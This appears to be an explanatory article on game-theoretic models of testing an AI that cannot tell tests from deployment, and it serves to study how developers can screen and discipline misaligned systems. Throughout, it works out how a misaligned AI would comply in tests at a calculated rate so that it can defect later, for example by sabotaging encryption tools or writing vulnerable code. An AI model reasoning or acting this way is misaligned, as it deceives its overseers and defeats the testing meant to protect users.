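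All these results assume that the user gives up a fixed amount of payoff to learn the exact probabilities of the AI's actions. A developer who runs an AI in simulated tasks sees only individual actions and has to estimate the probabilities from them. An assistant that complies 83.3% of the time would pass ten independent tests in a row about 16% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues leave testing with several random runs to future work, so their results do not directly apply to such a developer.

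## Running many tests that the AI cannot tell from deployment

A developer who can observe only single actions can still learn about an AI's compliance rate by running it many times. Chen and colleagues build their central model on such repeated runs. In this model, the developer loses nothing by testing and commits to a rule for testing and deployment. The AI has imperfect recall, so it cannot tell the tests from the real task.

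Testing achieves far more under these assumptions than when the AI can recognise a test. With enough tests, the developer can expose almost every misaligned AI, or make a misaligned AI comply often enough to be worth deploying. The better aim, and the number of tests it requires, depend on how much the AI gains by defecting and loses by complying.

### The misaligned AI's best reply

The AI has a single compliance probability, γ, so it complies with the same probability in every run, independently of the others. It cannot plan to defect only on the fifth run, because it cannot count the runs. An aligned AI chooses γ = 1 and passes every test.

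Suppose the developer runs one test and deploys the AI only if it complies, and that R = 1, so a misaligned AI gains as much by defecting in deployment as it loses by complying there. If the AI always complies, it is deployed and gets −1, and if it always defects, it fails the test and gets 0. It can do better by randomizing. If it complies with probability γ, it passes the test with probability γ, and deployment is then worth (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ to it on average.

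| Compliance probability, γ | Chance of passing | AI's average payoff in deployment | AI's overall payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | −1 | −1 |

The best choice is γ = 1/4. Three quarters of misaligned AIs then fail the test. The rest reach deployment, where they defect with probability 3/4.

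The same reasoning works for any R and any number of tests, as long as the developer deploys only after N clean tests.

1. The AI passes all N tests with probability γ^N.
2. In deployment it gets R with probability 1 − γ and −1 with probability γ, for an average of R − (R + 1)γ.
3. Its overall payoff is the product, γ^N[R − (R + 1)γ].
4. The slope of this payoff is Nγ^(N−1)[R − (R + 1)γ] − (R + 1)γ^N. Setting the slope to zero and dividing by γ^(N−1) gives N[R − (R + 1)γ] = (R + 1)γ.
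5. Solving for γ gives

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

The AI's payoff rises until γ reaches this value and falls beyond it, so this value is the AI's best response. This assumes that the AI chooses γ before its first run and does not change it.

The AI's compliance rate never exceeds R/(R + 1). At that rate, deployment is worth exactly 0 to the AI, and at any higher rate the AI would rather fail the tests. With N tests, the AI complies at N/(N + 1) of this maximum rate. That share is half with one test and 99% with 99 tests, because each extra test makes an AI that defects at a given rate less likely to be deployed.

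### Screening: how many misaligned AIs get through

More tests have two opposite effects on the share of misaligned AIs that pass. The AI complies more often, so it is less likely to fail any particular test, but it also has more tests to fail. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect always wins. One can see why by writing the pass rate as

γ^N = (N/(N + 1))^N × (R/(R + 1))^N.

As N grows, (N/(N + 1))^N falls from 1/2 towards 1/e, or about 0.37, and (R/(R + 1))^N falls towards zero. The product therefore falls towards zero, and in the limit only aligned AIs pass, which is the screening effect.

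How fast it works depends heavily on R.

| Tests | Pass rate if R = 1 | Pass rate if R = 9 | Pass rate if R = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 13.4% | 34.9% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.001% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.002% |

Ten tests are plenty for a misaligned AI with R = 1, but one with R = 99 still has a 13.5% chance of passing a hundred tests. A developer who initially saw a 50% chance that the AI was misaligned would therefore still see a 12% chance after it passed all hundred.

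When N and R are both large, a simple approximation gives the pass rate:

pass rate ≈ e^(−1) × e^(−N/(R + 1)).

For R = 99 and N = 100, this is e^(−2), or 13.5%. By the same formula, the developer needs about 3.6 × (R + 1) tests to let through only 1% of misaligned AIs. That is 360 tests for R = 99 and 36,000 for R = 9,999.

A real developer would not know R, so it could not calculate the required number of tests from this formula and would know only that more tests are better. A long clean record would be strong evidence against the AI being one that dislikes complying nearly as much as it likes defecting, but weak evidence against it being one that barely minds complying.

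The thousand-test argument for the coding assistant holds up surprisingly well against a strategic AI with R = 99. Under the argument's assumption of a fixed 1% defection rate, about 1 misaligned assistant in 23,000 would pass. The strategic AI also defects in at least 1% of runs. It chooses a rate of about 1.1%, so roughly 1 in 63,000 passes a thousand tests. But this rate now depends on the AI's preferences. With R = 9,999, the AI defects in only about 0.1% of runs, and a third of such AIs pass.

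### Disciplining: what the survivors do

The misaligned AIs that pass also behave better in deployment than they would have without tests, which is called the disciplining effect. They cannot tell that they have been deployed, so they keep complying at the same rate. With R = 99 and 100 tests, that rate is 98%. Only 13.5% of misaligned AIs reach deployment, and 2% of those defect there, so a misaligned AI does harm in about 0.27% of cases. If it could recognise the tests, it would do harm in every case.

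Similarly, factories that buy parts in bulk inspect a random sample from each delivery and return the whole delivery if the sample contains too many defects. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on this kind of quality control, explains that a small manufacturer may be unable to dictate how its suppliers work, but that suppliers will improve their processes to avoid costly returns. Inspection therefore catches bad deliveries and also makes them less common. Unlike a supplier, which makes money by delivering good parts, the AI in the main model would rather not be deployed than comply.

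Both effects appear in the developer's expected payoff. Aligned AIs always pass and comply, and misaligned ones pass with probability γ^N and then comply with probability γ, so the payoff is

(1 − π)G + πγ^N[(G + 1)γ − 1].

The part in square brackets is what the developer gets on average from a misaligned AI once it is in use. If γ is below 1/(G + 1), this is negative, and the developer wants as few misaligned AIs as possible to pass. If γ is above 1/(G + 1), the developer gains on average from using a misaligned AI, because its good work outweighs the damage it does when it defects.

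### When disciplining is the better aim

A misaligned AI is useful to the developer only if there is some compliance rate that both sides can accept. The developer needs a rate of at least 1/(G + 1). The AI will not go above R/(R + 1). The two ranges overlap when

R/(R + 1) > 1/(G + 1),

which simplifies to R > 1/G.

If G = 0.1 and R = 3, the developer needs the AI to comply at least 91% of the time, but the AI will comply at most 75% of the time. No testing rule can satisfy both conditions, so the developer's best option is to avoid deploying misaligned AIs. With perfect screening, the developer deploys only aligned AIs and earns (1 − π)G.

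Now take G = 4 and R = 1. The developer gains from any AI that complies more than 20% of the time, and the AI is willing to comply up to 50% of the time. At 50%, a deployed misaligned AI is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 to the developer, so it would be a waste to reject it. Chen and colleagues call the most the developer could earn in this way the maximal disciplining payoff. It consists of what aligned AIs contribute plus what misaligned AIs bring in when they comply at their ceiling:

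(1 − π)G + π(RG − 1)/(R + 1).

With an even chance of misalignment, the expected payoff is 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75. It would be 2.0 with perfect screening and 1.5 when deploying without testing.

An AI with a larger R, which gains more from doing harm, is easier to make use of because it has more to lose by failing the tests. It will therefore comply more for a chance to defect. That willingness to comply also makes it harder to screen out, as the pass rates above show.

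The condition is hard to meet for dangerous tasks. If one defection cancels the benefit of a million good uses, then G is one millionth, and disciplining makes sense only if the AI values defecting more than a million times as much as it dislikes complying. An AI that was almost indifferent to complying could meet that condition, but the developer would have to be very sure of the AI's preferences to rely on this.

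### Deploying after a set share of clean tests

Requiring a perfect record does little to exploit a disciplined AI. In the example with G = 4, R = 1 and π = 0.5, this rule earns the developer 2.03 with one test, 2.04 with two and almost exactly 2.0 with ten. The small surplus over the 2.0 from perfect screening comes from the few misaligned AIs that pass and comply more than 20% of the time. As the number of tests grows, these AIs' compliance rates get closer to the 50% ceiling, but hardly any of them pass.

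According to an abstract by the model's creators on OxTalks, Oxford University's listing of talks, a developer that can commit needs only finitely many tests to earn more than it would if it knew the AI's type. In this example one test is enough, but the developer has to change the rule to earn much more.

Chen and colleagues propose a cutoff rule, under which the developer deploys the AI if at least a certain share of the tests are clean. Suppose the cutoff is 45% and the developer runs a huge number of tests. By the law of large numbers, the share of clean tests will be very close to γ, the AI's compliance rate, so the AI will almost certainly fail if it complies 44% of the time and pass if it complies 46% of the time. If it complied more often than that, it would give up more of what it wants in deployment and hardly improve its chances of being deployed. A misaligned AI therefore does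 best by complying at a rate just above the cutoff.

As the number of tests grows, the developer can move the cutoff closer to the AI's ceiling of 50%. In the limit, it deploys every misaligned AI at a compliance rate of 50% and earns 2.75. Aligned AIs pass easily, since all their tests are clean.

Getting near this limit takes many more tests than screening does. The table shows the best cutoff for three different numbers of tests, and the outcome when the AI plays its best response to each cutoff.

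| Tests | Clean tests required | Misaligned AI's compliance rate | Share of misaligned AIs that pass | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 40% | 70% | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | about 430 | 45% | 84% | 2.52 |
| 10,000 | about 4,630 | 47% | 92% | 2.62 |
| Limit | just under half | 50% | 100% | 2.75 |

The developer has to leave a margin because luck affects the results when there are few tests. If the developer required 49 clean tests out of 100, an AI would need a compliance rate close to its ceiling to have a good chance of passing. At that rate, the AI would gain almost nothing from deployment, so it would do better to comply less and hope to pass by luck. The developer would then usually reject it.

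To choose the cutoff, the developer must know the AI's ceiling, which depends on R. Setting the cutoff too low can be worse than setting it too high. If the developer sets it at 60%, above the ceiling, misaligned AIs will not try to meet it and nearly all of them will fail. With many tests, the developer still earns 2.0. If it sets the cutoff at 10%, misaligned AIs comply just over 10% of the time and almost all of them pass. Deploying them leaves the developer worse off than rejecting them, and it earns about 1.75, less than it would by requiring a perfect record. A developer that is unsure of R should therefore never set the cutoff below its own break-even rate, which it can work out from G alone.

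The cutoff rule also requires some strange decisions. In the first row of the table, the developer deploys AIs that defected in up to 62 of 100 tests, even though it is certain they are misaligned. It must also reject an AI with 37 clean tests, even though that AI complies about 40% of the time and would be worth about 1 to the developer if deployed. Without a binding commitment, the developer would be tempted to deploy it, and the AI would have less reason to comply.

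### An AI that does not mind complying

So far, complying has cost the misaligned AI 1. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues let its payoff from complying, L, take other values. The same derivation, with L in place of −1, gives

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R − L),

or γ = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If all the AI's payoffs doubled, its choice would stay the same, so only the ratio of L to R matters. An AI with R = 99 and L = −1 behaves exactly like one with R = 1 and L of about −0.01. The slow screening at high values of R is therefore what one should expect from any AI with only a mild dislike of complying.

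If the AI is indifferent between complying in deployment and not being deployed, L is 0 and the ceiling disappears. The formula becomes γ = N/(N + 1), whatever the value of R. The pass rate is (N/(N + 1))^N, which is 50% for one test, 39% for ten and about 37% for any large number. Tests beyond the first few expose hardly any more misaligned AIs, but they do make misaligned AIs defect less often, because the defection rate is 1/(N + 1).

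Kovařík and colleagues work out this case for the coding assistant, which is tested 1,000 times and used 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant writes vulnerable code in about one run in a thousand. It has a 37% chance of passing every test. If it passes, it then writes about ten pieces of vulnerable code in deployment, compared with 10,000 for an assistant that recognised every test.

If the company initially puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50%, a clean record lowers it to 27%. The fixed-rate calculation gave the same figure for an assistant that happened to defect in 0.1% of runs, but here the assistant chooses that rate because it best balances passing the tests against defecting. The company may still be right to deploy, because each use has only about a 0.027% chance of going wrong. Deployment is worthwhile as long as a vulnerability does less than about 3,700 times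 as much harm as a good use does good. If the assistant could recognise tests, deployment would be worthwhile only if a vulnerability did no more harm than a good use does good.

The AI's choice does not depend on how many times the company will use it, because extra uses multiply its payoff from deployment without changing the tradeoff between passing and defecting. The number of defections therefore grows with use. After a thousand tests, a misaligned assistant that passed would write about a thousand pieces of vulnerable code over a million uses. To expect fewer than one such piece, the company would need at least as many tests as uses. In the model, the company cannot withdraw the assistant after finding the first vulnerability, though a real company presumably would.

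Despite these results, Kovařík and colleagues warn that a company cannot make the harm as small as it likes by running more tests if the AI can sometimes be sure that it is in deployment, or if it can do harm that the tests would miss.

### An AI that wants to be deployed anyway

The outcome changes again if L is positive, meaning that the misaligned AI would rather comply than not be deployed. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI of this kind as its main example. The AI gets 10 from defecting in deployment and 1 from complying. If the developer demands a perfect record, the formula gives the following results.

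| Tests | Compliance rate | Pass rate | Defection rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 74% | 55% | 26% |
| 5 | 93% | 68% | 7% |
| 9 or more | 100% | 100% | 0% |

To see why nine tests are enough, suppose that the AI always complies and considers defecting in 0.1% of runs. Defecting in deployment gives it 9 more than complying, so its average payoff there would rise by 0.009. But with nine tests, it would have a 0.9% chance of failing one and losing the 1 it gets from complying in deployment, an expected loss of 0.009. The gain and the loss are equal, and with more tests the AI does better to comply every time. In general, the AI always complies once N reaches R/L − 1, so a single test is enough if R is no more than twice L.

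Both types now pass every test, so the developer learns nothing about the AI's type, just as when the AI recognises every test. But here the misaligned AI also complies after release, so the tests prevent all the harm in the model. With G = 4, the developer earns 4 from either type. If L were −1 and R still 10, the developer could earn at most about 3.77 on average, given an even chance of misalignment.

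The table also shows that the number of misaligned AIs exposed by tests is a poor measure of whether testing works. With five tests instead of two, more misaligned AIs pass (68% instead of 55%), but the chance that a misaligned AI both passes and defects falls from about 14% to 5%.

Nobody knows what value of L to expect in a real AI system. L compares complying with what would happen if the developer refused to deploy the AI, so it depends on that alternative as well as on the AI's goals. An AI that expected the developer to replace it with an aligned successor might prefer even a deployment in which it had to comply. One that expected a successor with goals like its own would have less to lose by failing a test, and Chen and colleagues note that it might be less disciplined as a result. Their model leaves out such successors and treats the deployment decision as the end of the game.

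If a developer runs enough tests to make an AI with a positive L comply every time, the developer can easily mistake it for an aligned AI, since both have perfect records. The mistake does no harm as long as the AI cannot tell tests from deployment. It would matter if the developer took the perfect record as proof of good intentions and used the AI for a task that had not been tested.

### Tests that cover several tasks

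Tewolde and colleagues extend the model to an AI that has more than one kind of task. For example, a developer might test a self-driving car in the city, on the highway and in bad weather, and then deploy it in all three. The AI can tell the tasks apart, but within each task it cannot tell a test from deployment, so it chooses a separate compliance rate for each task. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it may behave perfectly in one task to have a chance to defect in another.

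For example, suppose a misaligned coding assistant will build one web page and one encryption tool if the company deploys it. Its payoff is −1 for complying on either task, 1 for sabotaging the web page, and 9 for sabotaging the encryption tool. The company tests the assistant once on each task and deploys it only if neither test shows sabotage.

The assistant would build the web page properly 25% of the time if that were its only task, and the encryption tool 45% of the time if that were its only task. When it has both, its best reply is to build the web page properly every time and the encryption tool properly 40% of the time, because sabotaging web pages would risk its chance to sabotage the more valuable encryption tool. The company therefore learns nothing about the assistant's type from the web page test, which the assistant always passes, while the encryption test catches 60% of misaligned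 assistants.

When there are many tasks and tests, no simple formula gives the AI's best reply, and finding it is NP-hard in general. Tewolde and colleagues therefore compared several ways to compute it. A commercial program that guarantees the best reply failed to finish on testing problems with more than about 100,000 decision points and outcomes. Regret matching, a method that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, handled a problem with 4 million of these in about seven minutes. It found the best reply in the testing problems where the researchers could check, but they also constructed a case in which it settles on a very poor one. Before running a set of tests, a developer could use such methods to predict how a strategic AI would respond.

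In the coding example, the choice of test tasks matters a great deal. If the company tested only web pages, the assistant would build them all properly, pass every test, and sabotage every encryption tool.

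## How an AI chooses when it cannot tell which run it is in

The compliance rates in the last section are for a misaligned AI that settles on a rate before its first run and keeps to it. But the AI acts only during a run, when it has to guess whether it is in a test or deployment. Whether it would still want the same rate during the run depends on how it makes that guess and how much it thinks its choice controls.

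### The absent-minded driver

Economists have argued about this problem since *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) described an absent-minded driver who sits in a bar planning his trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

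The game with one test has the same structure if the developer deploys the AI only after a clean test. Leaving the highway corresponds to defecting, and driving on to complying.

| Driver | Payoff | Misaligned AI | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | 0 | Defects in the test | 0 |
| Leaves at the second exit | 4 | Complies in the test, defects in deployment | R |
| Passes both exits | 1 | Complies both times | −1 |

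The driver prefers the motel to the disastrous area, so he resembles an AI that would rather comply than not be deployed.

The driver and the AI each want to act differently at two points that they cannot tell apart, and no fixed choice achieves this. Tossing a coin once before the game would not help, even if the AI could remember the result, because the AI would still comply in both runs or defect in both, for an average payoff between −1 and 0. To have any chance of complying in the test and defecting in deployment, it must randomise afresh in each run. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that fresh randomising can beat every fixed plan only when a player may face the same information set more than once in a single play of the game.

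The driver's best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives him 4/3 on average. For an AI with R = 1, the best plan is to comply with probability 1/4, as in the last section, which gives it 0.125 on average.

### Second thoughts during a run

Suppose the AI has adopted this plan and is now in a run. If it played the game 100 times, it would go through 100 tests and, on average, 25 deployments. Counting runs this way, it puts the chance that it is in a test at 100/125, or 0.8.

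The AI might treat its present choice as separate from its choice in the other run, where it expects to comply with probability 1/4.

- If it complies now, there is a 0.8 chance that it has just passed the test. Deployment is then worth 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. There is also a 0.2 chance that it is already in deployment and gets −1. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
- If it defects now, it gets 0 in a test and 1 in deployment, for an average of 0.2.

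Because both choices are worth the same, the AI has no reason to abandon its plan.

Alternatively, the AI might think that it is choosing a new compliance rate, γ′, for both runs at once. If it still believes that it has a 0.8 chance of being in a test, the new rate is worth

0.8(γ′ − 2γ′²) + 0.2(1 − 2γ′) = 0.2 + 0.4γ′ − 1.6γ′².

This is highest at γ′ = 1/8, where it is 0.225, compared with 0.2 for the original plan. The AI would therefore prefer to halve its compliance rate, although it has learned nothing new, since it always knew it would find itself in a run. The lower rate looks better because the AI still assumes a 20% chance that it is already deployed, even though complying at that rate would have made deployment less likely.

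The AI would not keep to the new rate either. If it complied with probability 1/8, it would be 8/9 sure that it was in a test, and would then prefer a rate of 3/16. The only rate it would not want to revise is 1/6. Judged in advance, that rate is worth 0.111 to the AI, which is less than it would get by keeping to its original plan. The same thing happens to the driver, who plans to drive on with probability 2/3, prefers 1/3 when he reaches an exit, and would stay with his choice only at 4/9.

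### Beliefs and choices

Philosophers call a belief about one's own place in a situation a self-locating belief. The two main rules for forming such beliefs give the AI different estimates of how likely it is to be in a test.

Under the self-indication assumption, the AI counts runs, as in the calculation above, and its chance of being in a test is 0.8. Under the self-sampling assumption, it divides the probability of each complete course of the game equally among the runs in that course. At γ = 1/4, the game ends after one run with probability 3/4 and has two runs with probability 1/4, so the chance of being in a test is 3/4 + 1/8, or 0.875.

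These rules are also known as thirding and halving, after the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory after each waking. When she wakes, she should put the chance of heads at 1/3 under self-indication and 1/2 under self-sampling.

The AI also needs a rule for judging a choice. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define the two main candidates for games like this one. Under causal decision theory, the AI considers only the effects of its present act, so it takes its behaviour in the other run as given. Under evidential decision theory, it treats its present choice as evidence of what it does in every run that looks the same, so it evaluates a change in that choice as if it applied to all of them.

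Two of the four pairings always agree with the best advance plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this for causal decision theory with self-indication, the pairing that left the AI indifferent at 0.2. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved it for evidential decision theory with self-sampling. An AI that uses this second pairing gives each outcome of the game the same probability as it would have in advance, so it ranks the possible rates in the same order.

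Each pairing gives the following rates in the game with one test and R = 1. The last row is for the AI that reconsiders both runs without revising its beliefs.

| How the AI reasons | Compliance rate | Chance that it passes and then defects | Payoff judged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, self-indication | 25% | 18.8% | 0.125 |
| Evidential, self-sampling | 25% | 18.8% | 0.125 |
| Causal, self-sampling | 31% | 21.5% | 0.117 |
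| Evidential, self-indication | 22% | 17.4% | 0.124 |
| New rate for both runs, self-indication beliefs held fixed | 17% | 13.9% | 0.111 |

The last row differs slightly from evidential decision theory with self-indication. A consistent evidential reasoner would notice that changing the rate also changes the odds of being in a test, and would arrive at 22% instead of 17%.

Mismatched rules can also cost a player money. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that, in Beauty's case, would pay her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and cost her $1 if it landed tails. She is offered it every time she wakes. If she follows self-sampling and causal decision theory, she expects to gain 5 cents each time and accepts. But she loses twice when the coin lands tails, so over the whole experiment she loses 45 cents on average. With self-indication, she would refuse the bet. She would also refuse it if she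 combined self-sampling with evidential decision theory, because she would realise that accepting once means accepting every time.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) generalises part of this argument to problems in which the payoffs from each waking add up. In such problems, a causal reasoner who follows self-indication always maximises her total payoff, while one who follows self-sampling sometimes does not. The payoffs in the testing game do not add up, because what the AI gains by complying in a test depends on what it does in deployment.

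### Is there a right answer?

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the example contains no paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do at that exit, though he knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other. He therefore has no reason to abandon his plan to drive on with probability 2/3.

In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept this as one reasonable view but not the only one. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that a change of mind is a single event, when identical circumstances will lead him to think the same way again. That question is harder to dismiss for an AI that starts each run from the same saved state, since any argument that persuades it in one run should persuade it in the other. But this only supports treating the two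 choices as linked, not holding the beliefs fixed while changing the choices, which produced the 1/8 and the 1/6.

*Rational updating at the crossroads* (2024) reaches a probability of driving on that differs from almost all earlier answers, and argues that it is consistent over time and safe from bets that guarantee a loss.

The problem is more realistic for an AI than for a driver. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that people can copy an AI, erase its memory and run it in a simulated environment, so the details of such cases can be completely clear. The AI may know exactly how the tests work and be unsure only about which run it is in.

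Causal reasoning also agrees with the advance plan in some cases where nobody runs the AI itself beforehand. In Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses between taking one closed box and taking that box together with a visible $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking the $1,000 as well, because the predictor has already made its prediction. But if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may be the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that an agent who thinks it has a 50% chance of being the simulation expects to gain $499,500 more by taking only the closed box.

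They then consider predictors that do not simulate the agent. If the predictor's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's, suitable self-locating beliefs still make the best advance plan acceptable to a causal reasoner. If it changes abruptly, in some cases no reasonable beliefs make that plan acceptable. A developer who judged an AI by predicting its behaviour, without running it, might therefore influence a causal reasoner in much the same way as one who tested it.

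### How far the testing results depend on this

Chen and colleagues assume that the AI either keeps to a plan made in advance or reasons in a way that leads to the same choices. They make this assumption because they are interested in capable, strategic AIs, which they expect to avoid making choices that conflict with their earlier plans. An AI that reasons differently will comply at a different rate, so the numbers in the last section will be wrong for it.

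The size of the error can be worked out for the AI that reconsiders all its runs with fixed beliefs. If the developer requires N clean tests, the same calculation as above gives a stable rate of

γ = N/(N + 2) × R/(R + 1),

compared with N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1) for an AI that keeps to its plan. When there are many tests, the two rates are almost the same, but small differences add up over a long series. With R = 99 and 100 tests, the reconsidering AI complies 97.1% of the time instead of 98%. Its chance of passing every test is 5.1% instead of 13.5%. The developer exposes more misaligned AIs than it expected, although those that pass defect slightly more often.

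The main screening result depends less on how the AI reasons than these figures do. None of the reasoners in the table above would pass a given test with probability higher than R/(R + 1), the ceiling from the last section. Their chance of passing N tests is therefore at most (R/(R + 1))^N, which approaches zero as N grows. With R = 99, that chance is at most 37% for 100 tests and 0.004% for 1,000.

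Disciplining is more fragile. A causal reasoner with self-indication can always accept the best advance plan, but it may accept other plans too. Suppose such an AI always defects and the developer requires at least two clean tests. Complying in the present run would gain the AI nothing, since it expects to defect in the other tests and fail anyway. It has no reason to change, even though it would do better by complying more often across all runs. In the last section's example, with G = 4, R = 1 and a cutoff of 38 clean tests out of 100, the developer would then earn 2.0 instead of 2.35.

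Evidential reasoning with self-sampling avoids this trap when the AI has only one kind of decision to make, because the AI considers changing all its runs together. With several kinds of decision, the AI can still fall into it. The coding assistant that builds web pages and encryption tools might always sabotage both. Switching to building just one of them properly would not get it deployed, because it would still fail the test on the other.

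This analysis assumes the AI can randomise at a chosen rate, which the language models in Foster's experiment mostly failed to do. The formulas are therefore better for predicting whether more tests would make a strategic AI comply more or less often than for predicting how often any current model would comply.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer might be able to influence how its AI reasons, since this may depend on the AI's architecture. The developer could even choose an inconsistent combination, such as evidential decision theory with self-indication. In the game with one test, this combination would reduce the chance of harm from a misaligned AI only from 18.8% to 17.4%. The developer would also need a reliable way to instil a decision theory in an AI whose goals it had failed to control.

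Some researchers think that AI systems may realistically have welfare in the near future, in which case repeatedly running such a system with altered memories might be wrong. The models leave this out because their payoffs depend only on what happens in deployment. If what happens to an AI during a test matters morally, there may be a moral reason against running a thousand tests, even when the computing costs nothing.

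## Testing when the developer cannot bind itself to a rule

The results so far for an AI with imperfect recall assume that the developer fixes the number of tests and the deployment rule in advance and keeps to them. Chen and colleagues also analyse a developer that makes no such commitment. After each test it decides whether to run another, and at the end deploys the AI if that looks worthwhile. The AI still cannot tell the tests from the real task.

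A developer that only wants to keep misaligned AIs out does almost as well without the ability to bind itself to a rule as with it. But if it hoped to benefit from misaligned AIs that mostly comply, it loses all of that benefit when it cannot bind itself.

### Which equilibrium to look for

When the developer's rule is fixed, the AI has a one-player problem, which always has a best solution. Without a fixed rule, each side's best choice depends on the other's, so solving the model means finding an equilibrium. Every finite game between players who forget nothing has a Nash equilibrium, but *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives an example of a finite game with a forgetful player that has no Nash equilibrium.

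*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) illustrates the problem by adding a policeman to the story of the absent-minded driver. The driver is now a fugitive, and a camera at the second exit is certain to catch her. The policeman waits either at the first exit or further along the highway, and she escapes if he picks the wrong place.

Suppose the policeman waits in each place half the time. The driver then escapes half the time, whether she always takes the first exit or always drives on. If she tosses a coin at each exit, she escapes only 37.5% of the time, because she sometimes passes the first exit and then leaves at the second. However the policeman behaves, randomising never beats the better of her two fixed plans. But if she settles on a fixed plan, he will wait where he can catch her, and she will want to switch to the other plan, so no pair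 of strategies is stable.

An equilibrium would exist if the player could toss one coin before setting out and remember the result at each exit. Tewolde and colleagues exclude this in their 2024 paper on imperfect-recall games because it would give the player a memory.

Chen and colleagues therefore use a weaker concept from Lambert and colleagues, the multiselves agent equilibrium, which treats each decision as if a separate self were making it. A player considers changing only its present action, takes the other players' behaviour as given, and evaluates the change using the combination of causal decision theory and self-indication from the last section. The strategies are in equilibrium if no such change would help at any decision the players actually reach. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium.

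In the chase, the driver stays on the highway with probability 62% at each exit, and the policeman waits at the first exit 45% of the time. Leaving and driving on therefore look equally good to her whichever exit she is at. Before the chase starts, her chance of escape is 38%, but it would be 55% if she always took the first exit. She doesn't switch to that plan because she considers changing only one choice at a time.

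Every Nash equilibrium is also a multiselves equilibrium, but some multiselves equilibria are not Nash equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a multiselves equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse for a player than the player's best plan. The main equilibria that Chen and colleagues find in the testing game are also Nash equilibria, because the AI's compliance rate in each is also the best plan it could choose in advance.

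### Why screening survives

Screening is the best the developer can do when R is at most 1/G, because a misaligned AI will not comply more often than the developer's break-even rate, 1/(G + 1). The developer therefore cannot profit from an AI that it knows to be misaligned.

An aligned AI never defects, so one failed test proves that the AI is misaligned. The developer then prefers not to deploy it, even without a prior commitment. A misaligned AI can foresee this, so it chooses the same rate as it would under commitment, N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

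The developer must also be willing to deploy an AI with a clean record. It will be if the expected gain from aligned AIs is at least as large as the expected loss from misaligned ones that passed:

(1 − π)G ≥ πγ^N[1 − γ(G + 1)].

Solving for π gives the highest prior at which a clean record is good enough:

π ≤ G / (G + γ^N[1 − γ(G + 1)]).

The table applies this to the earlier example in which G = 0.1 and R = 3.

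| Tests available | Misaligned AI's compliance rate | Share of misaligned AIs that pass | Highest prior at which the developer deploys after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 9% |
| 1 | 38% | 38% | 31% |
| 3 | 56% | 18% | 60% |
| 10 | 68% | 2.2% | 95% |
| 20 | 71% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

A developer that starts out thinking the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned needs at least three tests before it will act on a clean record. With twenty tests, it earns 0.0499, compared with 0.05 if it could see the AI's type. Unless the developer starts out certain that the AI is misaligned, some number of tests is enough for it to act on a clean record.

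This result holds only if the AI has imperfect recall. Chen and colleagues show that a developer that cannot commit to a rule gains nothing by testing an AI that remembers its tests.

### Why disciplining unravels

When R is above 1/G, a developer that can bind itself to a rule can profit even from misaligned AIs. With G = 4, R = 1 and π = 0.5, as before, the developer breaks even on a misaligned AI that complies 20% of the time.

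Suppose the developer runs one test and says it will refuse any AI that fails.

1. If the AI believes this, it complies 25% of the time.
2. An AI that fails the test is certainly misaligned, but deploying it would still bring the developer 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = 0.25 on average. The developer deploys it after all.
3. If the AI expects this, the test no longer affects its chance of deployment, so it always defects.
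4. Deploying an AI that always defects costs the developer 1, so it goes back to refusing AIs that fail.

The only compliance rate at which this cycle stops is the developer's break-even rate. If misaligned AIs complied more often than 1/(G + 1), the developer would want to deploy every AI whatever its record, and the AI would then do best by always defecting. If they complied less often, the developer would refuse every AI that failed a test and would use all the tests it had. With enough tests, the AI's best reply would then be a rate above 1/(G + 1). So in equilibrium

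γ = 1/(G + 1).

At this rate, a deployed misaligned AI is worth G/(G + 1) − G/(G + 1) = 0 to the developer. All the developer's profit comes from aligned AIs, which gives it

(1 − π)G.

Chen and colleagues prove that the highest payoff the developer can get in a multiselves equilibrium equals the perfect screening payoff, even though some misaligned AIs still reach deployment.

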